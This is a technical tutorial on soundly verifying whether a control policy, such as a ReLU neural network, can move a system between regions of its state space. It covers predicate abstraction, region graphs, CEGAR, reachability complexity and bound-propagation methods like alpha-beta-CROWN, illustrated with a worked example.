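# Checking whether a policy can move between regions of its state space: sound over-approximation methods

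## What it means to ask whether a policy can move between regions

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state of a system. The system may be a car on a track, a robot arm stacking blocks or a truck delivering packages, and the policy may be a neural network, a decision tree or a hand-written program. Policy verification is the branch of formal methods (the use of mathematics to prove that hardware and software meet a specification) that deals with policies. Much of it involves checking whether a policy can ever take the system from one set of states to another. For the car, this might mean checking whether any permitted starting position leads to hitting a wall.

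One simulated crash proves that a policy can reach the wall, but runs without a crash prove that it can't only if they cover every start state and every outcome. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, enumerated everything their policies could do on a small racing task in under a second. The same enumeration ran out of memory on all their other problems; the truck problem alone has more than 11.7 million start states. Verifiers therefore group states into regions and work out which regions the policy might move between, counting every doubtful case as a move. The resulting graph contains every movement that can happen and possibly some that cannot, so if it has no route from the start to the wall, the policy cannot reach the wall.

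### States, guarded actions and the policy

The standard model is a transition system. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a set of states, a set of actions, a relation that lists which states can follow each state under each action, a set of initial states, and a labelling that gives the basic facts true in each state. A behaviour, or run, is a sequence of states, starting in an initial state, that some sequence of actions can produce.

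Vinzent and colleagues specify this model for policies that choose from a finite list of actions. A state assigns each variable an integer from its own bounded interval, and the state space is the set of all such assignments. Actions are defined by operators, each with a label (the name of the action), a guard (a condition the state must meet) and an update (a formula for the new values). Two operators may share a label, so one action can work differently in different states or have several possible outcomes in the same state, as when an attempt to move a block sometimes fails.

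A policy π assigns one action label to each state. Fixing the policy removes most transitions. A transition from s to t under action a remains only if π(s) = a. The result is the policy-restricted state space, which is the subject of all the questions below. Any uncertainty about an action's outcome remains, because it comes from the environment. A policy may also pick an action whose guard fails. Under Vinzent and colleagues' definition, execution then stops. Because a policy that gets stuck immediately counts as safe under this definition, safety is not evidence that a policy does its job.

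### A running example

Take a state x that is an integer from 0 to 10, say a position on a short track. The action "go" adds 3 and is available when x ≤ 7. The action "back" subtracts 1 and is available when x ≥ 1. The policy is a very small neural network built from ReLU units, where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). It picks "go" exactly when

d(x) = 2·ReLU(2−x) + ReLU(x−3) − 2·ReLU(x−4.5) − 1.2

is positive, and "back" otherwise. A network with one output per action normally takes the action with the largest output, so d is best read as the score of "go" minus the score of "back".

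| x | 2·ReLU(2−x) | ReLU(x−3) | 2·ReLU(x−4.5) | d(x) | action | next x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 | go | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | go | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 | back | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 | back | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | back | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −0.2 | back | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 | −1.2 | back | 5 |
| 7 | 0 | 4 | 5 | −2.2 | back | 6 |
| 8 | 0 | 5 | 7 | −3.2 | back | 7 |
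| 9 | 0 | 6 | 9 | −4.2 | back | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 7 | 11 | −5.2 | back | 9 |

The policy chooses "go" at 0 and 1 and "back" everywhere else. The action it chooses is always available, so it never gets stuck. At 4 and 5, "back" is ahead by only 0.2.

A region is a set of states described by constraints. Here two predicates (yes-or-no conditions on the state), x ≥ 3 and x ≥ 7, divide the states into regions. States that satisfy the same predicates share a region, so the regions are low = {0, 1, 2}, middle = {3, …, 6} and high = {7, …, 10}. With n predicates there are up to 2ⁿ regions, since some combinations of answers may match no state. For example, no number is both at least 7 and below 3. Let the high region be unsafe.

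### The one-step test

Given regions A and B and an action a, the one-step test checks whether A contains a state s where the policy picks a, the guard of a holds, and a can lead to a state in B. Such an s is called a witness.

Without the policy, the system can cross from middle to high, because "go" leads from 4 to 7, from 5 to 8 and from 6 to 9. From 3, "go" leads only to 6, which is still in the middle region. Under the policy, the system can't cross, because the policy picks "back" at 4, 5 and 6, and "back" never leads upwards.

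The conditions must all hold at the same state. The policy picks "go" at states 0 and 1, and "go" crosses into the high region from states 4, 5 and 6, but no state satisfies both conditions. Checking the conditions separately takes less computation and can rule out a crossing, but it cannot establish that one exists.

A narrower check is common in work on reinforcement learning, the training of policies by trial and reward. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes "step-wise" verification, which checks whether the policy selects an unsafe action at or near a given state. In one of its examples, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and the property to prove is that the network never picks "forward" for any sensor noise within its bounds. This check does not cover where the action leads. It suits cases where someone can list the bad actions in advance,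 which is not possible in the running example because "go" is harmless at 0 and a violation at 4.

Running the one-step test on every pair of regions, including each region with itself, gives the region graph. Its nodes are the regions, and its edges are the crossings the verifier could not rule out.

| from | to low | to middle | to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | yes (2→1) | yes (0→3, 1→4) | no |
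| middle | yes (3→2) | yes (4→3, 5→4, 6→5) | no |
| high | no | yes (7→6) | yes (8→7, 9→8, 10→9) |

Without the policy the graph has exactly one more edge, from middle to high.

### Neighbouring questions with different answers

It is easy to confuse the one-step test with similar-sounding questions. The example of going from high to low shows how much the answers can differ.

| question about high and low | answer |
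|---|---|
| Can some state in high enter low in one step? | no |
| Can some state in high enter low within k steps? | no for k ≤ 4, yes for k ≥ 5 (7→6→5→4→3→2) |
| Can some state in high ever enter low? | yes |
| Does every state in high eventually enter low? | yes; 10 needs eight steps |
| How likely is entry within five steps, if all four states are equally likely starts? | 1/4, since only 7 is close enough |

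A safety claim normally covers any number of steps. Vinzent and colleagues define a safety property as a pair of conditions, one for start states and one for unsafe states. A violation is a run of any length from a state that meets the start condition to one that meets the unsafe condition. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about behaviour over time, the claim is written "always not unsafe". It can also be stated using the reachable set, which is all the states the system can occupy at a given step, or at any step, from a given start region. From low, the policy in the example can reach only 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the reachable set contains no state in high.

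Limiting the check to k steps makes the problem simpler but the result weaker. Vinzent and colleagues built such a bounded checker to compare with their own method. It searches for an unsafe path of a given length, adds one step if it finds none, and needs another copy of the network in the query for every step. In the racing task, it found crashes three steps from the start. On a block-stacking problem with six blocks, it found no violation, but in twelve hours it reached only paths of four to six steps, depending on the size of the network, leaving longer paths unchecked. In the table above, a checker that stopped at four steps would miss the arrival at step five.

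The probability of reaching a region needs weights on the outcomes and has its own methods, which come later.

### Why a missing path is a proof

An over-approximation is a set or model that contains every real behaviour and possibly some impossible ones. A method is sound if it never reports a possible crossing as impossible, and complete if it always reaches a correct yes or no, given enough time. The region graph is an over-approximation of the policy-restricted state space, so if it has no path from one region to another, the policy cannot move between them in that direction.

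A start region is a region that contains at least one start state, and an unsafe region is one that contains at least one unsafe state. Suppose every state lies in exactly one region, and the graph has an edge from region A to region B whenever the one-step test from A to B succeeds for some action.

*Proposition.* If the region graph has no path from a start region to an unsafe region, then no run of the policy from a start state reaches an unsafe state.

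*Proof.* Take any run s₀, s₁, …, sₙ of the policy from a start state s₀, and write R(s) for the region that contains s. By induction on i, the graph has a path from a start region to R(sᵢ). For i = 0 this is immediate: R(s₀) contains s₀, so it is itself a start region, and a path with no edges will do. Now suppose that the graph has such a path to R(sᵢ). The run moves from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁ by the action a = π(sᵢ). Hence sᵢ is a state of R(sᵢ) in which the policy picks a, and a leads from it into R(sᵢ₊₁). The one-step test succeeds with sᵢ as its witness, the graph has the edge, and adding that edge gives a path to R(sᵢ₊₁). If sₙ were unsafe, R(sₙ) would be an unsafe region and the graph would have a path from a start region to an unsafe one. By assumption it has none. ∎

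The argument requires only that every state of the run lies in some region and that every real crossing has an edge. The induction does not depend on the number of states, so it also holds when there are infinitely many. Extra edges do not make the argument unsound, so a verifier that cannot decide a one-step test in time can keep the edge. Graf and Saidi (1997) relied on this in *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS*. For each predicate, their tool tried to prove that the predicate holds after a given step, or that it fails. If it could prove neither, it left the predicate open so that the successor covered both cases, which made the result less precise but kept it correct.

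In the example, the edges from low lead to low and middle, and the edges from middle lead to the same two regions. By the proposition, a system that starts anywhere in {0, …, 6} never enters the high region. The set {0, …, 6} is an inductive invariant, meaning that it contains the start states and the system cannot leave it. If the system starts in low, this set is larger than necessary, because the system never visits 5 or 6. The graph cannot show this because 5 and 6 share a region with 3 and 4.

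### Why a path is only a suspicion

The proposition does not show that a path in the region graph matches a real run. The path may be spurious, meaning that it exists in the over-approximation but not in the system. Confirming that the policy can make the move requires a witness. For one step, the witness is a concrete state, which anyone can check by evaluating the policy once and applying the action. For a longer path, it is a concrete run.

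A graph can contain spurious paths even when every edge is exact. Adding the predicate x = 5 to the running example gives the regions {0, 1, 2}, {3, 4, 6}, {5} and {7, …, 10}. The graph has an edge from {0, 1, 2} to {3, 4, 6}, with 0→3 as a witness, and an edge from {3, 4, 6} to {5}, with 6→5 as a witness. Together these edges form a path from {0, 1, 2} to {5}, but the path is spurious because no run that starts in {0, 1, 2} ever reaches 6.

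*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) gives an exact test for whether such a path corresponds to a real run. The test starts with the start states in the path's first region, computes all their successors, and keeps those in the second region. It repeats this step for each later region, using the states it has just kept. The path corresponds to a real run if and only if none of these sets is empty. The paper's example has twelve values in four regions of three. From {1, 2, 3} the system can reach all of {4, 5, 6}, and from there only 9 in the region {7, 8, 9}. The only transition into the last region leaves from 7, so the fourth set is empty. In the running example, the first two sets are {0, 1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the third is empty because 3 and 4 lead to 2 and 3.

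Showing that one path to the target is spurious does not prove the target unreachable. With the three original regions, a run can enter middle only at 6 and leave it for low only from 3, so no run follows the path high, middle, low in two steps. But high does reach low, by a path that stays in middle for three further steps. A verifier has to rule out every path to the target in the graph, usually by refinement, which means splitting regions or tightening bounds until the spurious paths disappear. In a finite state space, splitting can in principle continue until each region holds a single state and the graph is exact. Vinzent and colleagues reached that extreme in their racing task, where they could prove nothing safe until the predicates distinguished all states.

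The asymmetry extends beyond safety. Clarke and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of temporal properties about all runs, any property that holds in an over-approximation of this kind also holds in the real model. Properties that require some run to exist do not carry over, because the run that satisfies them may be spurious. A region graph with extra edges therefore cannot establish a natural mixed requirement from the lecture slides *Model Checking, Abstractions and Reductions* (2022), that from every state in every execution some continuation leads to a reset.

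A statement that is true of all runs may also be false in the region graph. Under the policy, every state in the middle region reaches low within four steps. But the region graph has an edge from middle to itself, which allows an endless path that never leaves middle, so the proof fails. Clarke and colleagues make the same point with a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If green and yellow are merged into one region, the abstract light can stay there forever, although the real light always returns to red.

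### Where the idea comes from

The general theory is older than its use on policies. In *Abstract interpretation*, Cousot and Cousot (1977) proposed analysing a program by computing with descriptions of its possible values instead of the values themselves. Each elementary program construct acts on these descriptions by an order-preserving function, so a wider input description never yields a narrower output. Together the functions give a system of equations, and an extreme solution describes the whole program. Cousot and Cousot also showed how to tell when such an analysis is consistent with the program's formal meaning, and how to cut short a computation that would otherwise never end. In *Model Checking and Abstraction* (1994), Clarke, Grumberg and Long applied related techniques to model checking, the exhaustive exploration of a system's states. They built the abstract model directly from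 the program text, without constructing the full model.

Graf and Saidi introduced predicate abstraction, the version with yes-or-no conditions used above. They worked with guarded assignments, much like the operators here, and used the interactive theorem prover PVS in a fully automatic way for the one-step reasoning. For a simple communication protocol, their tool submitted 34 implications to the prover and produced a graph of five abstract states in 68 seconds. The tool also verified a retransmission protocol from Philips without help from the user. Earlier proofs of that protocol had depended on auxiliary invariants supplied by hand.

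Vinzent and colleagues applied the method to neural policies. The definitions carried over almost unchanged, but the one-step test became hard because it must now account for the network. Fixing the policy also removes transitions, and in several of their benchmarks this shrank the graph so much that verifying the policy took less time than running the same analysis while ignoring the policy. They note that their networks were small, with two hidden layers of at most 64 units each. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) lists the method's requirements as access to the network's internals, a formal model of the environment, and hand-picked predicates. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) added automatic refinement to address the reliance on hand-picked predicates,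 and *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extended the approach to upper bounds on the probability of an unsafe run.

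## Why an exact answer is expensive

Verifiers use over-approximation because working out exactly which states a policy can reach takes a lot of computation. The network is hard to analyse even for one step, a run links many steps together, and a safety claim usually puts no limit on the number of steps.

### A single decision

The basic exact question about a network is whether some input that satisfies one set of linear inequalities produces an output that satisfies another. The one-step test contains this question, because the verifier must check whether one action has the highest score at some state in the region. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) claimed that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a power of the problem's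 size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, accepted the claim but found gaps in the proof. Katz and colleagues had used the input itself as the certificate, without showing that an input with few enough digits always exists. Sälzer and Lange's certificate instead lists whether each ReLU unit is on (it passes its input through) or off (it outputs 0). Once these settings are fixed, the network is a linear function, and finding a suitable input is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. Choosing the settings is the hard part, because k units have up to 2ᵏ combinations. If k stays below a fixed limit, the whole problem takes polynomial time.

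To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, Sälzer and Lange encoded logical formulas as networks. They started from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT formula has n true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each offering three conditions of which at least one must hold. The task is to satisfy every clause at once. Each variable becomes an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and the network has one hidden layer and one output:

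y = Σᵢ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − tⱼ)

Here tⱼ is the sum of three terms, one for each variable in clause j. The term is x if the variable should be true and 1 − x if it should be false. The expression in square brackets is the distance of xᵢ from ½, so it reaches its maximum of ½ only when xᵢ is 0 or 1. When all inputs are 0 or 1, the final sum subtracts 1 for every clause that fails. The output therefore equals n/2 if and only if the inputs describe a solution.

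The clauses (a or b or c), (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d) are all satisfied when a, b and c are 1 and d is 0, which gives y = 2. If b changes to 0, the second clause fails and y falls to 1. If a changes to ½ instead, every clause still holds, but y falls to 1.5. Katz and colleagues used a different method to exclude values between 0 and 1, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it excludes none of them.

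The same network can serve as a policy that picks "go" whenever y is greater than n/2 − ¼. Any input that scores this high rounds to a solution, so the policy picks "go" somewhere in this box if and only if the formula has a solution. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even when all weights and biases come from just three values: one negative, one positive and zero.

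NP-completeness describes the worst case over all networks, including those built to encode puzzles, so it does not predict the running time for a particular trained network. The policy in the running example has three ReLU units and so eight possible on/off combinations, but only four occur as x goes from 0 to 10. In the middle region, the first unit is always off and the second is always on, so only the third can vary, which leaves two cases. d(x) is x − 4.2 at x = 3 and 4, and 4.8 − x at x = 5 and 6. It is negative at all four states, so the policy never picks "go" there.

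### Several steps at once

A verifier can decide exactly whether a policy can cross between regions within L steps by unrolling the system. It treats the states s₀, s₁, …, s_L as unknowns and adds constraints that link each state to the next. Each step needs its own copy of the network because the network receives a different state each time. All the copies must be in one query because each step must start from the state the previous step produced.

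For a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, one step involves 128 ReLU units and ten steps involve 1,280. The number of possible on/off combinations rises from 2¹²⁸, about 3 × 10³⁸, to 2¹²⁸⁰, about 10³⁸⁵. Solvers avoid trying most of them, but the worst case grows exponentially with the number of steps. Vinzent and colleagues' bounded checker solves queries of this kind.

Extra steps have much the same effect as extra layers. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) converts a network with six hidden layers into one with a single wide hidden layer, which takes seven steps to do what the original does in one.

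Linking steps together can make an exact answer hard to compute even in a system with only two state variables. Bazille, Bournez and colleagues (2016) studied piecewise affine maps in *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability*. Such a map divides the state space into finitely many pieces with flat sides, and on each piece the next state is a linear function of the current state plus a constant. They proved that deciding whether a continuous piecewise affine map can go from one region to another within T steps is NP-complete in two or more dimensions. In this result, the size of the problem grows with T itself. They left open the case where it grows only with the number of digits in T.

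The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a given list of numbers add up to a target. One coordinate of the state stores the running total. The other stores the choices as base-5 digits, with 4 for "take this number" and 1 for "skip it". At each step, the map adds the next number to the total if the next digit is 4, then removes that digit. For the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and the target 9, the start state with digits 4, 1, 4 reaches the target, since 3 + 6 = 9. A region of start states contains every possible list of choices, so the verifier has to find out whether any of them reaches the target. With a single start state, the verifier only has to run the map for T steps, which takes polynomial time.

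### No limit on the number of steps

If every variable is an integer from a bounded interval, the state space is finite and the question is decidable, meaning some algorithm always reaches the correct answer. The verifier can explore from the start states until it finds no new ones. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. The running example has 11 states, while a system with six such positions has 11⁶, or about 1.8 million, and one with ten has about 26 billion.

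Rounding real numbers to a fixed precision also makes the state space finite. Bazille and colleagues proved that reachability with no time limit is then PSPACE-complete in two or more dimensions. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

With exact real numbers, the question can become undecidable: no algorithm answers every case correctly. The proofs concern piecewise affine maps, and a ReLU policy in a linear system produces such a map. Suppose the next state is x′ = Ax + Bu, where A and B are matrices and the network supplies the control u. While every ReLU unit keeps its setting, the network computes u = Kx + k for some matrix K and vector k. Substituting this gives

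x′ = (A + BK)x + Bk,

which is affine. The states that share a combination of settings form one piece, and there are finitely many combinations. The whole map is continuous because ReLU networks are. A policy that picks from a list of actions also gives a piecewise affine map if each action has an affine effect, but this map can jump where the choice changes.

If x in the running example could be any real number from 0 to 10, the map would have four pieces. The policy would pick "go" below 1.4 and between 4.2 and 4.8, and "back" elsewhere. The policy would also be unsafe, because a system starting at 1.3 would move to 4.3 and then to 7.3, which is in the high region. The safety proof in the previous section therefore depends on x being an integer.

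*Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems* (Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon, 1994) proved that repeatedly applying a piecewise-linear map in two dimensions can carry out any computation. A real coordinate has unlimited digits, which can serve as memory. No algorithm can decide reachability for all such maps, because it would also decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

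This does not settle the matter for ReLU policies, because the piecewise affine maps they produce might all be easy cases. Schilling and Zimmermann ruled this out by building a network that simulates a two-counter machine, a simple program with numbered lines and two counters. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it, or jumps to another line if it is zero. No algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether it halts.

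The state of the controlled system consists of the current line number p and the two counters. Each step of the system executes one instruction. A few ReLU units are enough for each part. For example, the expression

a = ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − ℓ) + ReLU(p − ℓ − 1)

equals 1 when p = ℓ and 0 at every other integer, so it detects whether the program is at line ℓ. If that line adds 1 to a counter c, the new value is c + a. If it subtracts 1, the new value is ReLU(c − a), which never falls below zero. To test for zero, the network can use ReLU(1 − c), which is 1 when c = 0 and 0 when c is a larger integer.

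The system reaches the line marked "stop" if and only if the program halts. Reachability is therefore undecidable even for a network with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and integer weights, starting from a single state. The environment just takes the network's output as the next state, so it adds no difficulty. All the values are integers, but the counters have no upper limit, so the result does not apply to bounded integers.

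For linear systems, including those that switch between several linear modes, Schilling and Zimmermann gave a procedure that checks exactly whether the target is reachable after 0 steps, 1 step, 2 steps and so on. The procedure eventually finds a crossing if one exists, but it may run forever if none does, so it can't be relied on to prove safety.

The exact limits depend on the dimension and on whether the map is continuous. The table combines results from the works above with those from *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (Varonka and Watanabe, 2025), *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (2023), *Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise affine dynamical systems* (Blondel, Bournez and colleagues), and *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (Löfberg, 2026). An injective map never sends two different states to the same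 state.

| map on real-valued states | question | status | source |
|---|---|---|---|
| one affine piece, any dimension | does one point reach another? | polynomial time | Varonka and Watanabe |
| piecewise affine, dimension 1 | does one point reach another? | open, even with two pieces | Varonka and Watanabe |
| two pieces, injective, dimension 1 | does one point reach another? | decidable | *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* |
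| piecewise affine, dimension 2 | does one point reach another? | undecidable | Koiran and colleagues |
| piecewise affine with jumps allowed, dimension 2 | does every run converge to zero? | undecidable | Blondel and colleagues |
| continuous piecewise affine, dimension 3 | is zero globally asymptotically stable? | undecidable | Löfberg |

Global asymptotic stability means that every run converges to zero and that runs starting close to zero stay close. Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, proved that this property is undecidable for linear systems with ReLU controllers. Löfberg extended the result to linear model predictive control, in which the controller solves a small optimisation problem at every step. The problem remains undecidable even with a prediction horizon of one step, three state variables and six inputs.

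Löfberg stresses that undecidability rules out an algorithm that works for every controller, but verifiers can still prove properties of particular ones. A general method must sometimes return an inconclusive result, check only sufficient conditions for the property, or fail to stop on some cases.

### What over-approximation gives up and gains

A verifier that over-approximates will give some false "yes" answers, but it can replace one long query with many short ones, each containing a single copy of the network. With 20 regions and four actions, there are at most 20 × 20 × 4 = 1,600 one-step tests. For the network with two layers of 64, each test involves 128 ReLU units, while an exact query for ten steps involves 1,280. A region graph built from the one-step tests covers runs of any length. If a single test is too hard to decide, the only consequence is an extra edge in the graph. With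 many predicates, however, there can be too many regions to handle.

The same approach works for continuous motion. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (2026) describes a method that bounds the network's output at the start of each control interval, then follows the motion while the control stays constant. But the errors from separate steps add up. Bounding several steps together gives tighter results but takes more computation (Nath, Yin and Chou, *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, 2025).

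Over-approximation methods are also limited to small networks. Nath and colleagues report that these tools handle controllers with at most a few hundred neurons, because the bounds become too loose for larger networks. Their own motion planners are far larger, so they fix the planned path in advance and verify a separate controller of at most 100 neurons that follows that path.

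## Bounding what a neural network can choose across a region

The hard part of the one-step test is determining whether the network picks a given action anywhere in a region. A verifier can therefore begin by listing every action the network might pick in each region. An action that is not on a region's list adds no edges from that region. Like the region graph, the list may contain extra entries but must not omit any that are actually possible.

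### Comparing scores before bounding them

Bounding each action's score separately over the region is a poor way to find which actions the network can choose, because all the scores depend on the same state and often rise and fall together. The network picks the action with the highest score, so this method rules out an action only if its highest possible score is below another action's lowest. The two score ranges can overlap even when one action scores lower than the other at every state in the region.

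In the running example, let "go" have the score 2·ReLU(2−x) + ReLU(x−3) and "back" the score 2·ReLU(x−4.5) + 1.2, so that their difference is d. For x between 5 and 6, the score of "go" is x − 3, which ranges from 2 to 3, and the score of "back" is 2x − 7.8, which ranges from 2.2 to 4.2. Both ranges are exact, but they overlap, so comparing them can't rule out "go". The difference d is 4.8 − x, which is at most −0.2, so "back" scores higher throughout the interval.

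The verifier should therefore subtract one action's score from the other's before computing bounds. This adds almost no computation because each score is a linear function of the last hidden layer, so their difference is too, and its weights are one action's weights minus the other's.

With more than two actions, an action is impossible in a region if at every state some other action scores higher, and that other action can differ from state to state. Suppose x runs from 0 to 1 and three actions have the scores 0.4, x and 1 − x. The first action never wins, because one of the others always scores at least 0.5, but neither of them beats it on the whole interval. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how α,β-CROWN, a widely used verifier, handles "or" conditions like this one, where at least one of several inequalities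 must hold at each state. It bounds all the score differences at once and rules the action out on a piece of the region as soon as the bounds show that one other action scores higher across that piece. In the example, splitting the interval at 0.5 is enough.

The same technique works for regions that are not boxes. α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input, meaning one interval for each variable. If the region is the part of a box where x + y ≥ 3, the verifier can take the whole box and prove that, at every point, either x + y < 3 or the network does not choose the action.

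### Interval propagation

The cheapest method pushes an interval for every unit through the network, layer by layer. If the inputs h to a linear layer Wh + b lie between l and u, its outputs lie between

W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. The whole computation takes about as long as evaluating the network twice.

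In the middle region, 3 ≤ x ≤ 6, only the third unit of the running example is undecided. The first is off and outputs 0, and the second is on and outputs x − 3, which lies between 0 and 3. The third receives x − 4.5, which lies between −1.5 and 1.5, so its output lies between 0 and 1.5.

These intervals allow d to be as large as 0 + 3 − 2·0 − 1.2 = 1.8, so they don't exclude "go". This bound is far above any value the network can produce, because the intervals ignore that the second and third units depend on the same x. The second unit outputs 3 only at x = 6, while the third outputs 0 only when x ≤ 4.5.

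Intervals lose this information even when no unit is undecided. In the high region, 7 ≤ x ≤ 10, the second and third units are always on, so d is exactly 4.8 − x and never exceeds −2.2. Interval arithmetic evaluates the second unit at x = 10 and the third at x = 7, which gives an upper bound of 7 − 5 − 1.2 = 0.8. On any interval above 4.5, the upper bound is too high by exactly the interval's width. In a deeper network, each layer starts from the loose intervals of the previous layer.

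### Linear relaxation

A linear relaxation keeps the dependence on x by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of constants. A ReLU that is always on or always off is already linear, so it needs no approximation. For an undecided unit, whose input z ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the bounds are

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the end points of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). It lies above the ReLU because the ReLU is convex. The lower line, αz, passes through the origin. It never exceeds the ReLU because αz is at most z for positive z and at most 0 for negative z.

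To bound d from above, the verifier works backwards from the output. It starts by writing d as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. It replaces each unit with its upper line if the unit's weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative. It then writes each unit's input in terms of the previous layer and repeats these steps until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear function of the state that lies above d everywhere in the region. Its maximum over a box is easy to compute because it occurs where each variable with a positive coefficient is at its upper end and each variable with a negative coefficient is at its lower end.

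In the middle region, the third unit has the weight −2, so the verifier uses its lower line, α(x − 4.5). This gives

d ≤ (x − 3) − 2α(x − 4.5) − 1.2 = (1 − 2α)x + 9α − 4.2.

With α = ½, x cancels and the bound is 0.3. This is the true maximum over real x, which the network reaches at x = 4.5. For the lower bound on d, the verifier uses the upper line, (x − 3)/2, instead. x cancels again, and the bound of −1.2 is also exact.

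| region | intervals | linear relaxation, α = ½ | true range over real x |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 | −1.2 to 2.8 | −1.2 to 2.8 | −1.2 to 2.8 |
| middle, 3 ≤ x ≤ 6 | −4.2 to 1.8 | −1.2 to 0.3 | −1.2 to 0.3 |
| high, 7 ≤ x ≤ 10 | −8.2 to 0.8 | −5.2 to −2.2 | −5.2 to −2.2 |

In the low region, both actions correctly remain possible, since the policy picks "go" at 0 and "back" at 2. In the high region, the relaxation excludes "go", which intervals could not do. In the middle region, neither method excludes "go".

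The lines for an undecided unit depend on l and u, so the verifier needs bounds on the input of every hidden unit before it can bound the output. According to Li and colleagues, the simplest and tightest way to get them is to run the same backward procedure for each hidden unit, treating it as the output. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. Some verifiers instead work forwards through the network, using zonotopes (boxes that have undergone a linear map) to track how units depend on shared variables.

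### Choosing the slope

The choice of α can greatly affect how tight the bound is. In the middle region, the upper bound on d is the larger of 1.8 − 3α, the line's value at x = 6, and 3α − 1.2, its value at x = 3. The bound is 1.8 at α = 0 and α = 1, no better than interval bounds, and falls steadily from both ends to 0.3 at α = ½.

A real network has a separate α for every undecided unit, and the best values depend on which output the verifier is bounding. α,β-CROWN searches for them by gradient descent, the method used to train networks. Starting from α = 0 in the example, a step of 0.3 lowers the bound from 1.8 to 0.9. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is sound whenever the search stops. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) describe the optimised bounds as competitive with those from linear programming and still efficient to compute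 on graphics processors (GPUs).

Even the best α can leave a gap. Over the wider interval 1 ≤ x ≤ 6, all three units are undecided. The true maximum of d is 0.8, at x = 1. Intervals give 3.8, and the relaxation gives

d ≤ 0.6 + (0.2 − 2α)x + 9α,

which is lowest at α = 0.1, where it equals 1.5. The first two units have positive weights, so the verifier must use their upper lines, which contain no slope to adjust. The only way to bring those lines closer to the ReLU is to narrow the interval [l, u].

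### Branch and bound

Branch and bound narrows the intervals by dividing an undecided problem into smaller cases and bounding each one. If the verifier cuts 1 ≤ x ≤ 6 at its midpoint, 3.5, the relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.8 on the left piece and, with α = ½, 0.3 on the right. The true maximum is 0.8, so one cut makes the overall bound exact.

The general procedure keeps a list of undecided pieces. It takes a batch, bounds each piece, discards those where the bound settles the question, and splits the rest. It finishes when the list is empty. The pieces are independent, so a GPU can bound tens of thousands at once.

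With several inputs, the verifier must choose which one to cut. Cutting the widest is simple but often wasteful. α,β-CROWN can instead multiply each input's width by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound just computed, then cut the input with the largest product. If one input has coefficient 5 and width 1, and another has coefficient 0.1 and width 10, it cuts the first, because the bound varies by 5 across that input and only by 1 across the other.

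Splitting input ranges works well when there are few inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, but doing the same for the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes. With many inputs, the verifier instead splits on an undecided ReLU, handling the cases where it is on and off separately. In each case, the ReLU is exactly linear.

Splitting on a unit helps only if the verifier also uses the condition that defines each case. For example, when the third unit in the middle region is off, d is x − 4.2, and when it is on, d is 4.8 − x. If the verifier bounds each expression over the whole of 3 ≤ x ≤ 6, both bounds are 1.8, which is worse than the 0.3 it had before the split. This happens because it does not use the fact that the unit is off only when x ≤ 4.5.

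β-CROWN, the part of the tool that supplies the β in its name, puts the condition back with a multiplier. In the "off" case 4.5 − x is never negative, so for any β ≥ 0 the verifier can add β(4.5 − x) to an upper bound without making it invalid:

d ≤ x − 4.2 + β(4.5 − x).

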